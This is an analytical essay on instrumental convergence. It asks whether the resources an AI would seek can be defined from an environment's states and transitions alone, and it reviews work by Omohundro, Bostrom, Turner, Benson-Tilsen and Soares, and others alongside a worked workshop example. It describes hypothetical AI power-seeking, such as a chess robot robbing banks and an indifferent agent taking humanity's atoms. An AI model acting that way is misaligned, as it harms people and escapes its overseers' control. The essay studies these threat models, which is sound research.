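# Can the resources an AI would seek be identified from the structure of its environment?

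## Instrumental convergence and the problem of defining a resource

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims have reason to use many of the same means. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its actions based on what it expects them to lead to, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its final goal is what it values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because that helps with the final one. For example, a million dollars would help both a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants a yacht. Writers on AI safety apply the same idea to machines whose final goals nobody can specify or check in advance. Many of them expect that such machines would try to acquire resources, though some philosophers doubt that the argument supports this conclusion.

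The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from tampering, avoid destruction, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It therefore has reason to acquire both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks, since nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

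Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Later writers repeat a sentence from the 2008 paper: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes it in its entry *Instrumental convergence*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the drives into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chance of the agent's goal being achieved, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns, for example, because not filing would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would call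 this a drive. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and resource acquisition as convergent values.

Bostrom gives the example of an agent that values only calculating decimals of pi. It doesn't value matter or energy for their own sake, but more of them would let it build more computers and calculate more digits, so in many situations it has reason to gather them without limit. Even a modest goal can have this effect. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra material to check that it had really made 32, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. Bostrom allows that an agent may not find gathering resources worth the effort if it lacks the technology to do so easily, or if its rivals have already taken everything.

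Both critics and supporters of the thesis have kept resource acquisition on the list ever since. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, names it as one of the supposed common means before testing the thesis on agents with randomly selected desires. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects three recent formulations in a footnote, two of which mention resources. He objects that Bostrom's sentence combines a claim about what is useful with a claim about what agents will do. Money would serve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

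To count as a convergent means, something has to serve most goals better than the alternatives do, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a traveller to San Francisco. A $20,000 plane ticket would help her get there, but she has no reason to buy it if someone else is selling one for $400. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One candidate is raising the goal's probability, as in Bostrom's definition.

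### The circle

An AI will seek resources. Resources are what an AI with almost any goal would seek.

If the word "resource" has that definition, the prediction cannot fail. Should most agents turn out to ignore gold, then gold was never a resource, and should they all fight over some obscure isotope, the isotope was one all along. (The word "power" invites the same suspicion, since Joseph Carlsmith, in a passage that Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes, calls power useful "almost by definition".)

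Omohundro's list partly avoids the circularity. Space, time, matter and free energy are physical terms, so one can identify them without knowing what an agent wants, and the claim that more of them helps with almost any goal could turn out to be false. But the list doesn't define a resource or explain why these four things belong on it. It is also little help where the useful things are of another kind, such as passwords, committee seats or the centre squares of a chessboard. It even omits money, which the chess robot is supposed to want. Adding anything to the list requires a reason, and the obvious reason is that the thing is useful for almost any goal.

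Bostrom's text has the same difficulty. He never defines a resource, and he singles out time, space, matter and free energy as basic only because, with mature technology, they "could be processed to serve almost any goal". But this remark is not entirely circular, because the condition about technology matters. Ore is no use to an agent that cannot smelt it. Whether matter serves almost any goal therefore depends on what can be turned into what, and we can describe that without referring to anyone's goals. A non-circular account would try to define resources using only facts of this kind.

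Such an account would let an observer predict an agent's behaviour. If designers have succeeded in giving a system a particular goal, one can predict its behaviour from that goal, and if engineers have copied it from a human brain, one can reason from human motives. Bostrom offers convergence as a third route, for when the observer knows almost nothing about the agent's final goals. Tarsney describes the promise similarly. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals, but has some confidence that it is minimally rational about means, could still say something non-trivial about what it will pursue.

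Arbital illustrates this with an explorer who lands on a distant planet and finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. She cannot tell whether the builders made cars or computers, but she can tell that somebody built the thing, because moving material and energy around efficiently would help with a very wide range of projects. However, she already knows what energy is and that builders tend to need it. Identifying resources is harder without that knowledge. Suppose an analyst receives a complete description of an unfamiliar system, such as a market run by software or a company's internal network, as ten thousand numbered situations and a table of the moves between them, with no column headed "money" or "fuel". With a definition that worked from the table alone, she could predict which parts an agent of unknown purpose would try to control, and guard them before any agent arrived.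 Her prediction would have content because it could turn out to be wrong. With the circular definition, she would have to wait and see what the agents took.

### Describing a world without describing a goal

To ask whether the table is enough, we need a description of the world that separates what can happen from what anyone wants. Turner's *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* gives a small example. A man stands in the middle of a long hallway with a one-way door at each end. One door leads to a room full of apples and the other to a room full of bananas. In the few minutes he has, he can get apples, get bananas or stay where he is, but he can't get both fruits because the doors are one-way.

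A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the hallway example, the three states that matter are being in the hallway, in the apple room, and in the banana room. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as walking left. A *transition* is the change of state that follows, and it may involve chance. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state according to how good it is for the agent to be there. Together, these form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

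Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin with the version that has no reward in it. They write it as

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T \rangle, \qquad T : \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{S}),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, and $T$ the rule that takes a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. These three items make up the *environment structure*. Nothing in them says what any agent is after.

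The goal comes in separately. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. Given a reward function $R$ and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, the value of following $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

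Suppose the apple room is worth 1 per step, everything else is worth 0, and $\gamma$ is one half. Walking to the apples, one step away, gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$, while walking to the bananas gives 0. If the reward moves to the banana room, walking to the bananas gives 1 and walking to the apples gives 0. The best action has reversed although the hallway has not changed, so in this small world the structure alone does not determine where an agent will go.

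One comparison does hold whatever the goal. Suppose an agent can choose among a set of policies $\Pi_1$, and then gains some new ones without losing the old ones or paying for the addition, so that $\Pi_1 \subseteq \Pi_2$. Then, for any fixed way $V$ of valuing policies,

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi).$$

When an agent gains options and loses none, the best result within its reach cannot get worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this and notes that little follows from it. The added options may be worth nothing, and real acquisitions usually come with drawbacks and constraints. A free key to a third room off the hallway would harm nobody, but a man who wants only apples has no use for it. Showing that almost any agent would want an added option requires a further claim about the world or about the agents.

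Philosophers often prefer to use a *decision tree* instead. Tarsney's version has points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens, and a final outcome at the end of every branch. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice point. Together with the tree, it determines a *lottery*, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If the apple door sticks one time in ten and leaves the man with nothing, heading for the apples is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of apples and a 0.1 chance of no fruit. The set of lotteries available to the agent is again part of the structure. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number representing how much the agent values it, and on the standard assumption, a rational agent picks the lottery with the highest average utility. If apples have a utility of 1, bananas 0.6 and nothing 0, the man should try the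 apple door, because its average utility is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the bananas. If the utility of bananas were 0.95, he should head for the bananas instead.

Tarsney prefers decision trees to models in which rewards add up over time, partly because the utilities in a tree attach only to final outcomes and can rank them in any order. A discounted sum of rewards assumes something fairly specific about the form of an agent's goals, so a result that depends on it is a weaker basis for claims about goals in general.

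Utility functions also let us state what "more is better" would require. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a later edit of the Arbital entry, says it is sufficient for an agent to use every joule of energy it can reach that, for every plan, there is another that uses one more joule and has higher utility for the agent. Whether this condition holds depends on both the world and the goal. It fails for an agent whose goal fits inside a bounded region and takes bounded effort, and whose utility function also penalises large effects on the world. The condition also assumes that joules are what we should count, which a definition of "resource" would have to tell us.

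### Two meanings of "environment"

In AI research, the environment is what the agent acts on, and it does not include the agent's goal. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, criticized a public debate among well-known AI researchers for blurring this distinction. He thought they should have specified a task environment and stated their beliefs about the agent's likely objective before arguing about how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal.

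Economists in the tradition of Leonid Hurwicz, who studied economic systems as procedures for turning messages between people into decisions about who gets what, use the word "environment" more broadly. According to *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (Mount and Reiter, 1974), Hurwicz's environment includes everything the economy has to accept as given: the kinds of goods, the agents, and what each agent could consume, can produce, owns at the start, and prefers. Including preferences makes sense for his purposes, because someone comparing markets with central planning has to take people's tastes as they are and ask how well each system copes with them.

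The difference matters because economists judge an allocation, meaning who ends up with which goods, by whether it is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal. It is efficient when no change would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Suppose Ann likes only apples and Ben likes only bananas, but Ann has their only banana and Ben has their only apple. This allocation is inefficient, because a swap would make them both better off. If Ann liked only bananas and Ben liked only apples, the same allocation would be efficient, even though the goods, the people and everything they can physically do would be the same.

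A reader who comes from AI may therefore take an economist's theorem about all environments in a class for a theorem about structure, which it need not be. In one of their main results, Mount and Reiter define a class of environments by the algebraic form of the agents' utility functions, a condition with no counterpart in $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T \rangle$. Such results may still bear on what a resource is, but one has to check how much each one depends on the agents' preferences.

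The two camps disagree about how much can be predicted from an environment's states, actions and transitions alone. Zack Davis, whom Turner quotes, calls instrumental convergence "a fact about reality", about which plans exist, and not about AI psychology. Turner has some sympathy for this view, having once published a post titled *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence*. But he replies that reality determines only which paths are available. Predicting which path an agent will take, or which most agents would take, requires assumptions about the goals they might have and how they get from goals to plans. If he is right, any definition of "resource" that yields predictions includes such an assumption, even if it is unstated.

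## Tests that a definition of "resource" has to pass

If every definition of "resource" that yields predictions includes an assumption about goals, judging a definition requires finding that assumption. This can be hard, because a definition may seem to describe the world while one of its words refers to what agents want. Philosophers have argued about this more openly for power than for resources, and most of the argument applies to both.

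### Useful by definition

Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition" comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), his report on whether AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. In a footnote, he explains that by "power" he means roughly whatever is useful, in a particular environment, to many agents with many different aims. With this meaning, no observation could count against the claim that power helps most agents. But Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Other things equal, an agent with more options is more likely to be able to reach an outcome it prefers, though this is a claim about the world and could be false.

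Gallow argues that power is trivially useful if it means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs. Being useful amounts to helping you pursue your ends effectively, and a cost-free ability can't do any harm. Cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, he writes, but that gives no reason to expect superintelligent machines to seek either. His other objection matters more for prediction. Power of this kind is relative to an agent's ends, so an observer who doesn't know those ends can't tell what would count as power for that agent.

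If "power" means having more options, Gallow thinks it is no longer guaranteed to be useful. More options take longer to consider, and it isn't irrational to want a curated list. People with fewer options may also resent you for having more.

Tarsney quotes Gallow's charge because it might seem to apply to his own results. On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. He proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose the position with more power. He grants that this result is elementary but denies that it is a tautology, except perhaps in the sense that all mathematical truths are. People still learn from elementary results about idealized cases. Good's Theorem states that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility,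 and people find it informative although information is almost never free. They also learn from theorems about infinitely repeated games, which nobody has ever played. Tarsney's result also implies that an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach the position with more options, which isn't obvious from the definition.

Tarsney's definition of power mentions only the available lotteries, so someone could work out which of two positions gives more power without knowing anything about the agent, and then observe which one the agent chooses. In Carlsmith's footnote, helping agents is part of what "power" means, so we can't test whether power helps them. A definition of "resource" must let us establish that something is a resource independently of whether agents want it.

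### A small workshop

It helps to have a world small enough to work out by hand. The following one is an invented illustration and comes from none of the works discussed. A workshop has 10 units of energy, 12 of timber and 5 of paint, and can make three products:

| Product | Energy | Timber | Paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit of heat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If $c$, $h$ and $f$ are the numbers of chairs, units of heat and flags, all of them whole numbers, the possible production plans are those that satisfy

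$$c + h + f \le 10, \qquad 2c \le 12, \qquad f \le 5.$$

There are 231 such plans, including the plan to make nothing. All of this is part of the environment's structure, because none of it specifies what the owner wants.

A definition of "resource" has to settle whether being necessary for every product is enough to make something a resource. Every product here requires energy, but more energy wouldn't help every owner. An owner who wants only chairs can make six before the timber runs out, with four units of energy left over. Two more units of timber would give her a seventh chair, but more energy would be no use to her. An owner who wants only flags runs out of paint after five, so more energy wouldn't help her either. It would help an owner who wants only heat, because she uses up the energy, and an owner who values all three products equally, because she could make eleven things instead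 of ten.

Now suppose an analyst receives the workshop as 231 numbered situations and a table of the moves between them. Nothing in the table is labelled "energy", but she would notice that work always stops after exactly ten moves if the owner keeps going as long as possible. In a way she has found the energy, but a workshop with unlimited energy and a ten-hour deadline, where each product takes an hour, would have the same table.

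### Five tests

A definition that escapes the circle should pass these tests:

1. Every input is declared, including any distribution over goals, outcome description or list of goods.
2. The definition could turn out to exclude something we call a resource.
3. The answer survives redescribing the same world.
4. The definition ranks positions that involve trade-offs.
5. The definition supports a prediction about what agents pursue.

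The definition "a resource is whatever most goals would be better served by having more of" fails the first test. We can't apply it to the workshop without specifying which goals there are and how to count them. If the only goals are those of the three single-minded owners, energy, timber and paint each help one owner in three, so nothing is a resource. If we add ten owners who want various mixtures that use up the energy, energy becomes a resource, although the workshop hasn't changed. The answer depends on an assumption about goals that the definition doesn't state. Tarsney and Gallow avoid this problem by stating their assumptions about the probabilities of different utility functions. Those assumptions may be false, but readers can see and dispute them.

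Besides goals, a definition of "resource" has to declare what it means to promote a goal, which is Sharadin's question, and which outcomes count as different. Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which two different actions might lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which every outcome includes the choice that led to it. An agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to take time away from its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms. A small-world description can rule out this preference before the analysis begins, because its outcomes can leave out the choices that led to them.

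The second test is whether a definition excludes anything. "A resource is anything that would be useful to an agent with a use for it" fails, because it covers energy, birthday candles and everything else. Omohundro's list of space, time, matter and free energy does better, because it leaves out money. Leaving out money may be wrong, but a definition that can give a wrong answer has some content. Similarly, "a resource is an input that every product requires" excludes the workshop's timber and paint. Most people would reject the definition for this reason, which they can do only because it rules something out.

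The third test is harder to pass than it looks. Suppose we call one thing a greater resource than another if it makes more new results possible. The workshop has one unit of energy left and no timber or paint, and a neighbour offers the owner either two units of timber or one of paint. She could make a chair with the timber or a flag with the paint, so each adds one new result and they tie. But we could also have counted a flag that faces the street and a flag that faces the yard as different results. The paint would then add two results and the timber still only one, so the paint would be the greater resource, although nothing in the workshop has changed.

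A definition of "resource" must give the same answer after a redescription that adds and removes no information, such as renumbering the situations or measuring timber in half-units. Adding detail is harder to judge because somebody might care about the detail. If a definition's answer depends on how finely we describe outcomes, its author should state which description it uses and give a reason for choosing it. One possible reason is that agents care about the differences it captures, but this makes the definition depend on agents' goals again.

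Tarsney's simplest definition of power does badly on the fourth test, as he points out. It ranks one position above another only if the agent gains options and loses none. A free unit of paint meets this condition. But suppose the owner can swap one unit of energy for two of paint, leaving her with 9 energy, 12 timber and 7 paint. She could then make seven flags instead of at most five, but she could no longer make ten units of heat. Neither set of plans contains the other, so the definition doesn't rank them. Tarsney writes that most if not all real choices involve trade-offs of this sort. A definition need not settle every such case, but one that settles none will rarely apply to anything an agent does. Ranking this swap requires knowing something about how much flags matter compared with heat, so we should check for hidden inputs in any definition that ranks it.

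As for the fifth test, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he might fail and the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. If a resource is anything that would help an agent who already had it, his billion is a resource, but we can't predict from that whether he will seek it. Likewise, the chair-maker could make a seventh chair with two more units of timber, but she wouldn't give up two chairs to get them. Thorstad calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit, and argues that the second is much harder to establish.

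### A model with resources built in

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives one of the first mathematical versions of Omohundro's argument. Its model is useful for trying out the tests because it has an explicit set of resources and leads to theorems about when an agent will take them.

The universe in the model consists of $n$ separate regions. Each region $i$ is in some state from a set $S_i$, and at each time step the agent chooses an action for every region from a set $A_i$. The agent also holds some resources, which are a subset of a fixed set $\mathcal{R}$. It can allocate them among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. It can always stop, which requires no resources. Two functions then determine what happens in each region:

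$$T_i : A_i \times S_i \to S_i, \qquad T^R_i : \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{R}) \times A_i \times S_i \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{R}).$$

$T_i$ gives the region's next state. $T^R_i$ maps the region's allocated resources, action and current state to the resources that the agent gets back ($\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{R})$ is the set of all subsets of $\mathcal{R}$). An action can therefore use resources up, return them or produce new ones. The agent keeps any resources it doesn't allocate. One region can affect another only through the resources that the agent moves between them.

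The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these up, and picks a strategy with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if the region's state doesn't affect the total, so anything it does there is purely instrumental. The theorems are about what the agent will do in such regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action *null* if it produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that always returns the resources put into it and produces something new at least once. A cheap lunch that requires no resources to start is a *free lunch*. They give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because making panels uses energy that the panels later replace. Their formal condition is stricter than this example suggests, since every step must return at least what the agent put in.

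Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there doesn't compete for resources with at least one of its optimal strategies. By the first theorem, at least one optimal strategy then includes a non-null action in that region, so the agent can act there and still do as well as possible. For the second theorem, let $u$ be the best total utility the agent can achieve elsewhere without any resources from the region. If a cheap lunch in the region would supply what the agent needs for a plan worth more than $u$, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. The third theorem extends this result to an agent that cares about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most $\Delta u_i$, the same conclusion holds when the plan is worth more than $u + \Delta u_i$.

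Suppose two units of timber lie in a grove beside the workshop, and the owner can take them for free. If she wants only chairs and doesn't care about the grove, she can make six chairs without the timber and seven with it, so by the second theorem every optimal strategy includes taking it. If she wants only heat, she gets ten units either way, so only the first theorem applies and she does equally well by leaving the timber. If she wants chairs but also likes the grove as it is, she will still take the timber as long as the state of the grove matters less to her than one chair.

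Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their own example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that contain 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X and gaining a unit of energy, or it can use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives each region a weight. If a region has weight zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells, or all but one. If the weight is positive, the agent also changes the region, turning cells into 1s or burning them and leaving at most one 0.

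In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds these results unsurprising. As an analogy, he writes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He adds that if designers gave a large weight to the region where humans live, the agent would move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments obvious.

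Tarsney's defence of elementary results seems right here, though, because the proof is short but still constrains the debate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares were answering people like Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. In their model, abundance elsewhere isn't enough to make an indifferent agent spare a region. Someone who thinks the agent would spare it has to argue that what it could gain there isn't worth the resources needed to take it.

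The model doesn't tell us what a resource is. Its most important input for our purposes is $\mathcal{R}$, and whoever builds the model decides what is in $\mathcal{R}$ before the agent does anything. Tarsney objects that the model assumes a great deal about the environment, such as the division into regions and the rules by which resources produce more resources, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares state these assumptions openly, as they do most of the model's inputs. Gallow notes that they also assume a small-world decision. Utility depends only on the final states of the regions, so the agent can't object to the act of taking something.

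The model therefore fails the second test as a definition of "resource". Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that their notion is very general, and they use it for machines, techniques and the prerequisites of space travel as well as for energy and matter. A modeller could also count broken glass as a resource. Sweeping up glass would then be a non-null action, because it produces a new member of $\mathcal{R}$, even if glass is no use for anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also say that resources are never detrimental. The model guarantees this by letting the agent leave anything in $\mathcal{R}$ unallocated without penalty, but real resources can be a nuisance even when unused, as when stored timber takes up space and rots.

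Whether fetching timber counts as acquiring a resource also depends on how we describe the world. Suppose we treat the grove and the workshop as one region and record all the stocks as part of its state. The owner has the same options as before, and if she wants chairs she will still fetch timber from the grove. But $\mathcal{R}$ is now empty, so every action is null and the second theorem no longer applies.

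The theorems mostly don't cover trade-offs, because a cheap lunch never uses anything up. If fetching the timber used up one unit of energy, the chair-maker would still do it, since she has four to spare, but it would no longer be a cheap lunch. The Bit Universe does include trade-offs, since the agent may burn a 1 in a low-weight region to create a 1 in a higher-weight one. However, the weights are part of the agent's goal, so the ranking of regions comes from the goal and not from the environment.

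The model does best on prediction. The second theorem accounts for what actions use up and for the alternatives to them, and its conclusion is about what an optimal agent does, not only what would help it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares caution that the theorem may have little bearing on what a particular algorithm with limited computing power will find. The theorem also shows only that the agent will take some non-null action in the region, and which things it would take depends on the list.

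"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" has to supply the list of resources, $\mathcal{R}$, by hand when it applies its model to the Earth. A square metre of land receives on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and the biomass on an average square metre holds on the order of $10^8$ joules more. The paper argues that it is implausible that a superintelligent machine with no preferences about humans would consider this energy not worth the resources needed to take it. But the premise that energy belongs in $\mathcal{R}$ comes from physics, not from the model. An analyst with ten thousand numbered situations would first have to divide them into regions and work out what the agent can carry from one to another, and the model has no procedure for either.

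## Defining resources by the options they keep open

One way to define resources without listing them by hand is to count anything as a resource if having it enlarges an agent's *option set*. This is the set of outcomes, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about from its present position. Since the option set is part of the environment's structure, the definition seems to need no facts about what the agent wants.

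### Counting bundles

In the workshop, the owner's option set is the 231 bundles of chairs, heat and flags that she can make from 10 units of energy, 12 of timber and 5 of paint. We can measure how much a unit of energy, timber or paint matters by taking it away and counting the bundles she loses.

With one less unit of energy, she can no longer make ten things. A bundle of ten things has between zero and six chairs and between zero and five flags, and the rest is heat. That gives 42 combinations, but six chairs and five flags would make eleven things, so she loses 41 bundles. With one less unit of paint, she loses the 21 bundles that contain five flags. With one less unit of timber, she can't make a sixth chair, so she loses 15 bundles. Energy therefore ranks first, without any assumption about her goal.

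A definition of resources should exclude some things, and this count does. A thirteenth unit of timber adds no bundles, because a chair takes two units and the owner would be one short of a seventh chair. The count can also rank trade-offs that Tarsney's simplest definition could not. Swapping one unit of energy for two of paint would leave the owner with 206 bundles instead of 231, so by this measure she should refuse.

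However, the ranking depends on how we define a unit. If paint came in tins that each held enough for two flags, losing a tin would deprive the owner of 49 bundles, more than losing a unit of energy would. We can use the count to compare particular losses, but not to conclude that energy as such matters more than paint.

### Empowerment

Counting bundles works when every action has a certain result. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, which also covers actions with uncertain results. They treated the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the signal going in and its later sensor readings as the signal coming out. An agent's empowerment over $n$ steps is the capacity of this channel:

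$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,X_n \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the next $n$ actions, and $X_n$ is what the agent senses after them. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much information the actions give about the later reading. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, and the formula contains no reward function. A lever adds no empowerment if it does nothing or if its effects are pure noise.

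If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. Over ten moves, with waiting allowed, the workshop owner has $\log_2 231 \approx 7.85$ bits of empowerment. She would have 7.57 after losing a unit of energy, 7.71 after losing one of paint and 7.75 after losing one of timber, so the three resources rank in the same order as before.

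The answer changes if we look less far ahead. In five moves the owner can reach 56 bundles. Losing a unit of energy or timber wouldn't remove any of them, but losing a unit of paint would remove one, the bundle of five flags, so paint is the only resource over this shorter period. We can't determine from the workshop itself which period to use.

Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment for this reliance on an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it never converges as $n$ grows. They also describe two worlds that give an agent equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. An agent that wanted a particular state on the way and another at the end might be able to get both only in that world. Empowerment doesn't capture this difference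 because it measures the agent's options at one moment at a time.

### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues' own measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, starts from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single goal, represented by a reward function $R$, the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent can expect from state $s$. POWER averages this over many goals, with two corrections:

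$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and collects that reward whatever it does next. This leaves the rewards from the next step onwards, weighted by $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on. These weights add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns the total into a weighted average reward per step, which stays bounded as the agent becomes more patient and $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

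We could then call something a resource if having it puts the agent in a state with more POWER. One advantage of this definition is that, for a patient agent, POWER mostly reflects gains and losses that are hard to reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. For example, suppose a trader can exchange gold for cash, or cash for gold, in one step without loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, holding the gold and holding the cash differ in POWER by at most 0.01.

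POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version for limited agents, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five end states, two of which are hard to find because only one action in an astronomically large number leads to each. If each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing can expect ½, one that has found the three easy end states can expect ¾, and one that knows everything can expect ⅚. Similarly, a vault would be a resource only for someone who knows the combination. This version of POWER seems right, but it makes the definition depend on the agent's knowledge too.

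### Swapping rewards

Turner and colleagues work through a small environment with eight states. The agent starts at a junction, where it can switch itself off, go left or go right, and it can never return to the junction. Each side has an entrance followed by two states, which I label low and high. On the right, the agent can move between low and high and can stay in either indefinitely. On the left, it can stay in low, but from high it has to return to low at the next step.

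Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Being off has a POWER of ½, because the agent gets the same reward forever and ½ is its average. The low state on the right has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the better of two random numbers, since the agent can settle in whichever state it prefers. The low state on the left has

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

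which is about 0.61 when $\gamma$ is one half. It is lower than ⅔ because an agent that prefers high can be there only every other step.

These numbers depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contained only the goal of being off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't require choosing a distribution, because they compare each goal with rearranged versions of itself.

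Suppose a reward function makes going left better than going right, for example by assigning 1 to both low and high on the left and 0 everywhere else. Swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right better, because the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two share a partner. The swap doesn't always work in reverse, because if a reward function favours right by rewarding the agent for staying in high, swapping may not make left better, since the agent can't stay in high there.

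All the rearrangements of a reward function form its *orbit*. Turner and colleagues count how many reward functions in an orbit make each action optimal. In this environment, going right is optimal for at least as many as going left in every orbit. More generally, suppose the options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after $a'$, and the agent can reach the states involved only through those two actions. Then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make $a$ optimal as make $a'$ optimal.

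An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and can spend the long run in off, in low or high on the left, or in low or high on the right. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 to these five states. The agent goes right in 56 of them, goes left in 36 and switches off in 28. It always goes to the state with reward 10 unless that state is high on the left. There, it would have to spend half its time in low, so in half of those cases it gets a higher average by going to the state with reward 6.

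The same reasoning works in the workshop. Suppose the owner has to give up either a unit of energy or a unit of paint. Of the 231 bundles, she loses 6 either way and keeps 175 either way. Another 35 remain available only if she keeps the energy, and 15 only if she keeps the paint. If we take any utility function that gives every bundle a different value and rearrange the values in all possible ways, each of the 225 bundles she could still have is her favourite of those 225 equally often. She therefore prefers to keep the energy in 35 of every 225 rearrangements, prefers to keep the paint in 15, and is indifferent in the other 175. When she does have a preference, it is for keeping the energy by seven to three.

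### What the theorems assume about goals

In 2021 Turner described his earlier results as depending on maximal uncertainty about the agent's objective. The orbit theorems don't require this uncertainty, because they apply to every orbit separately, including the orbit of a reward function we know exactly.

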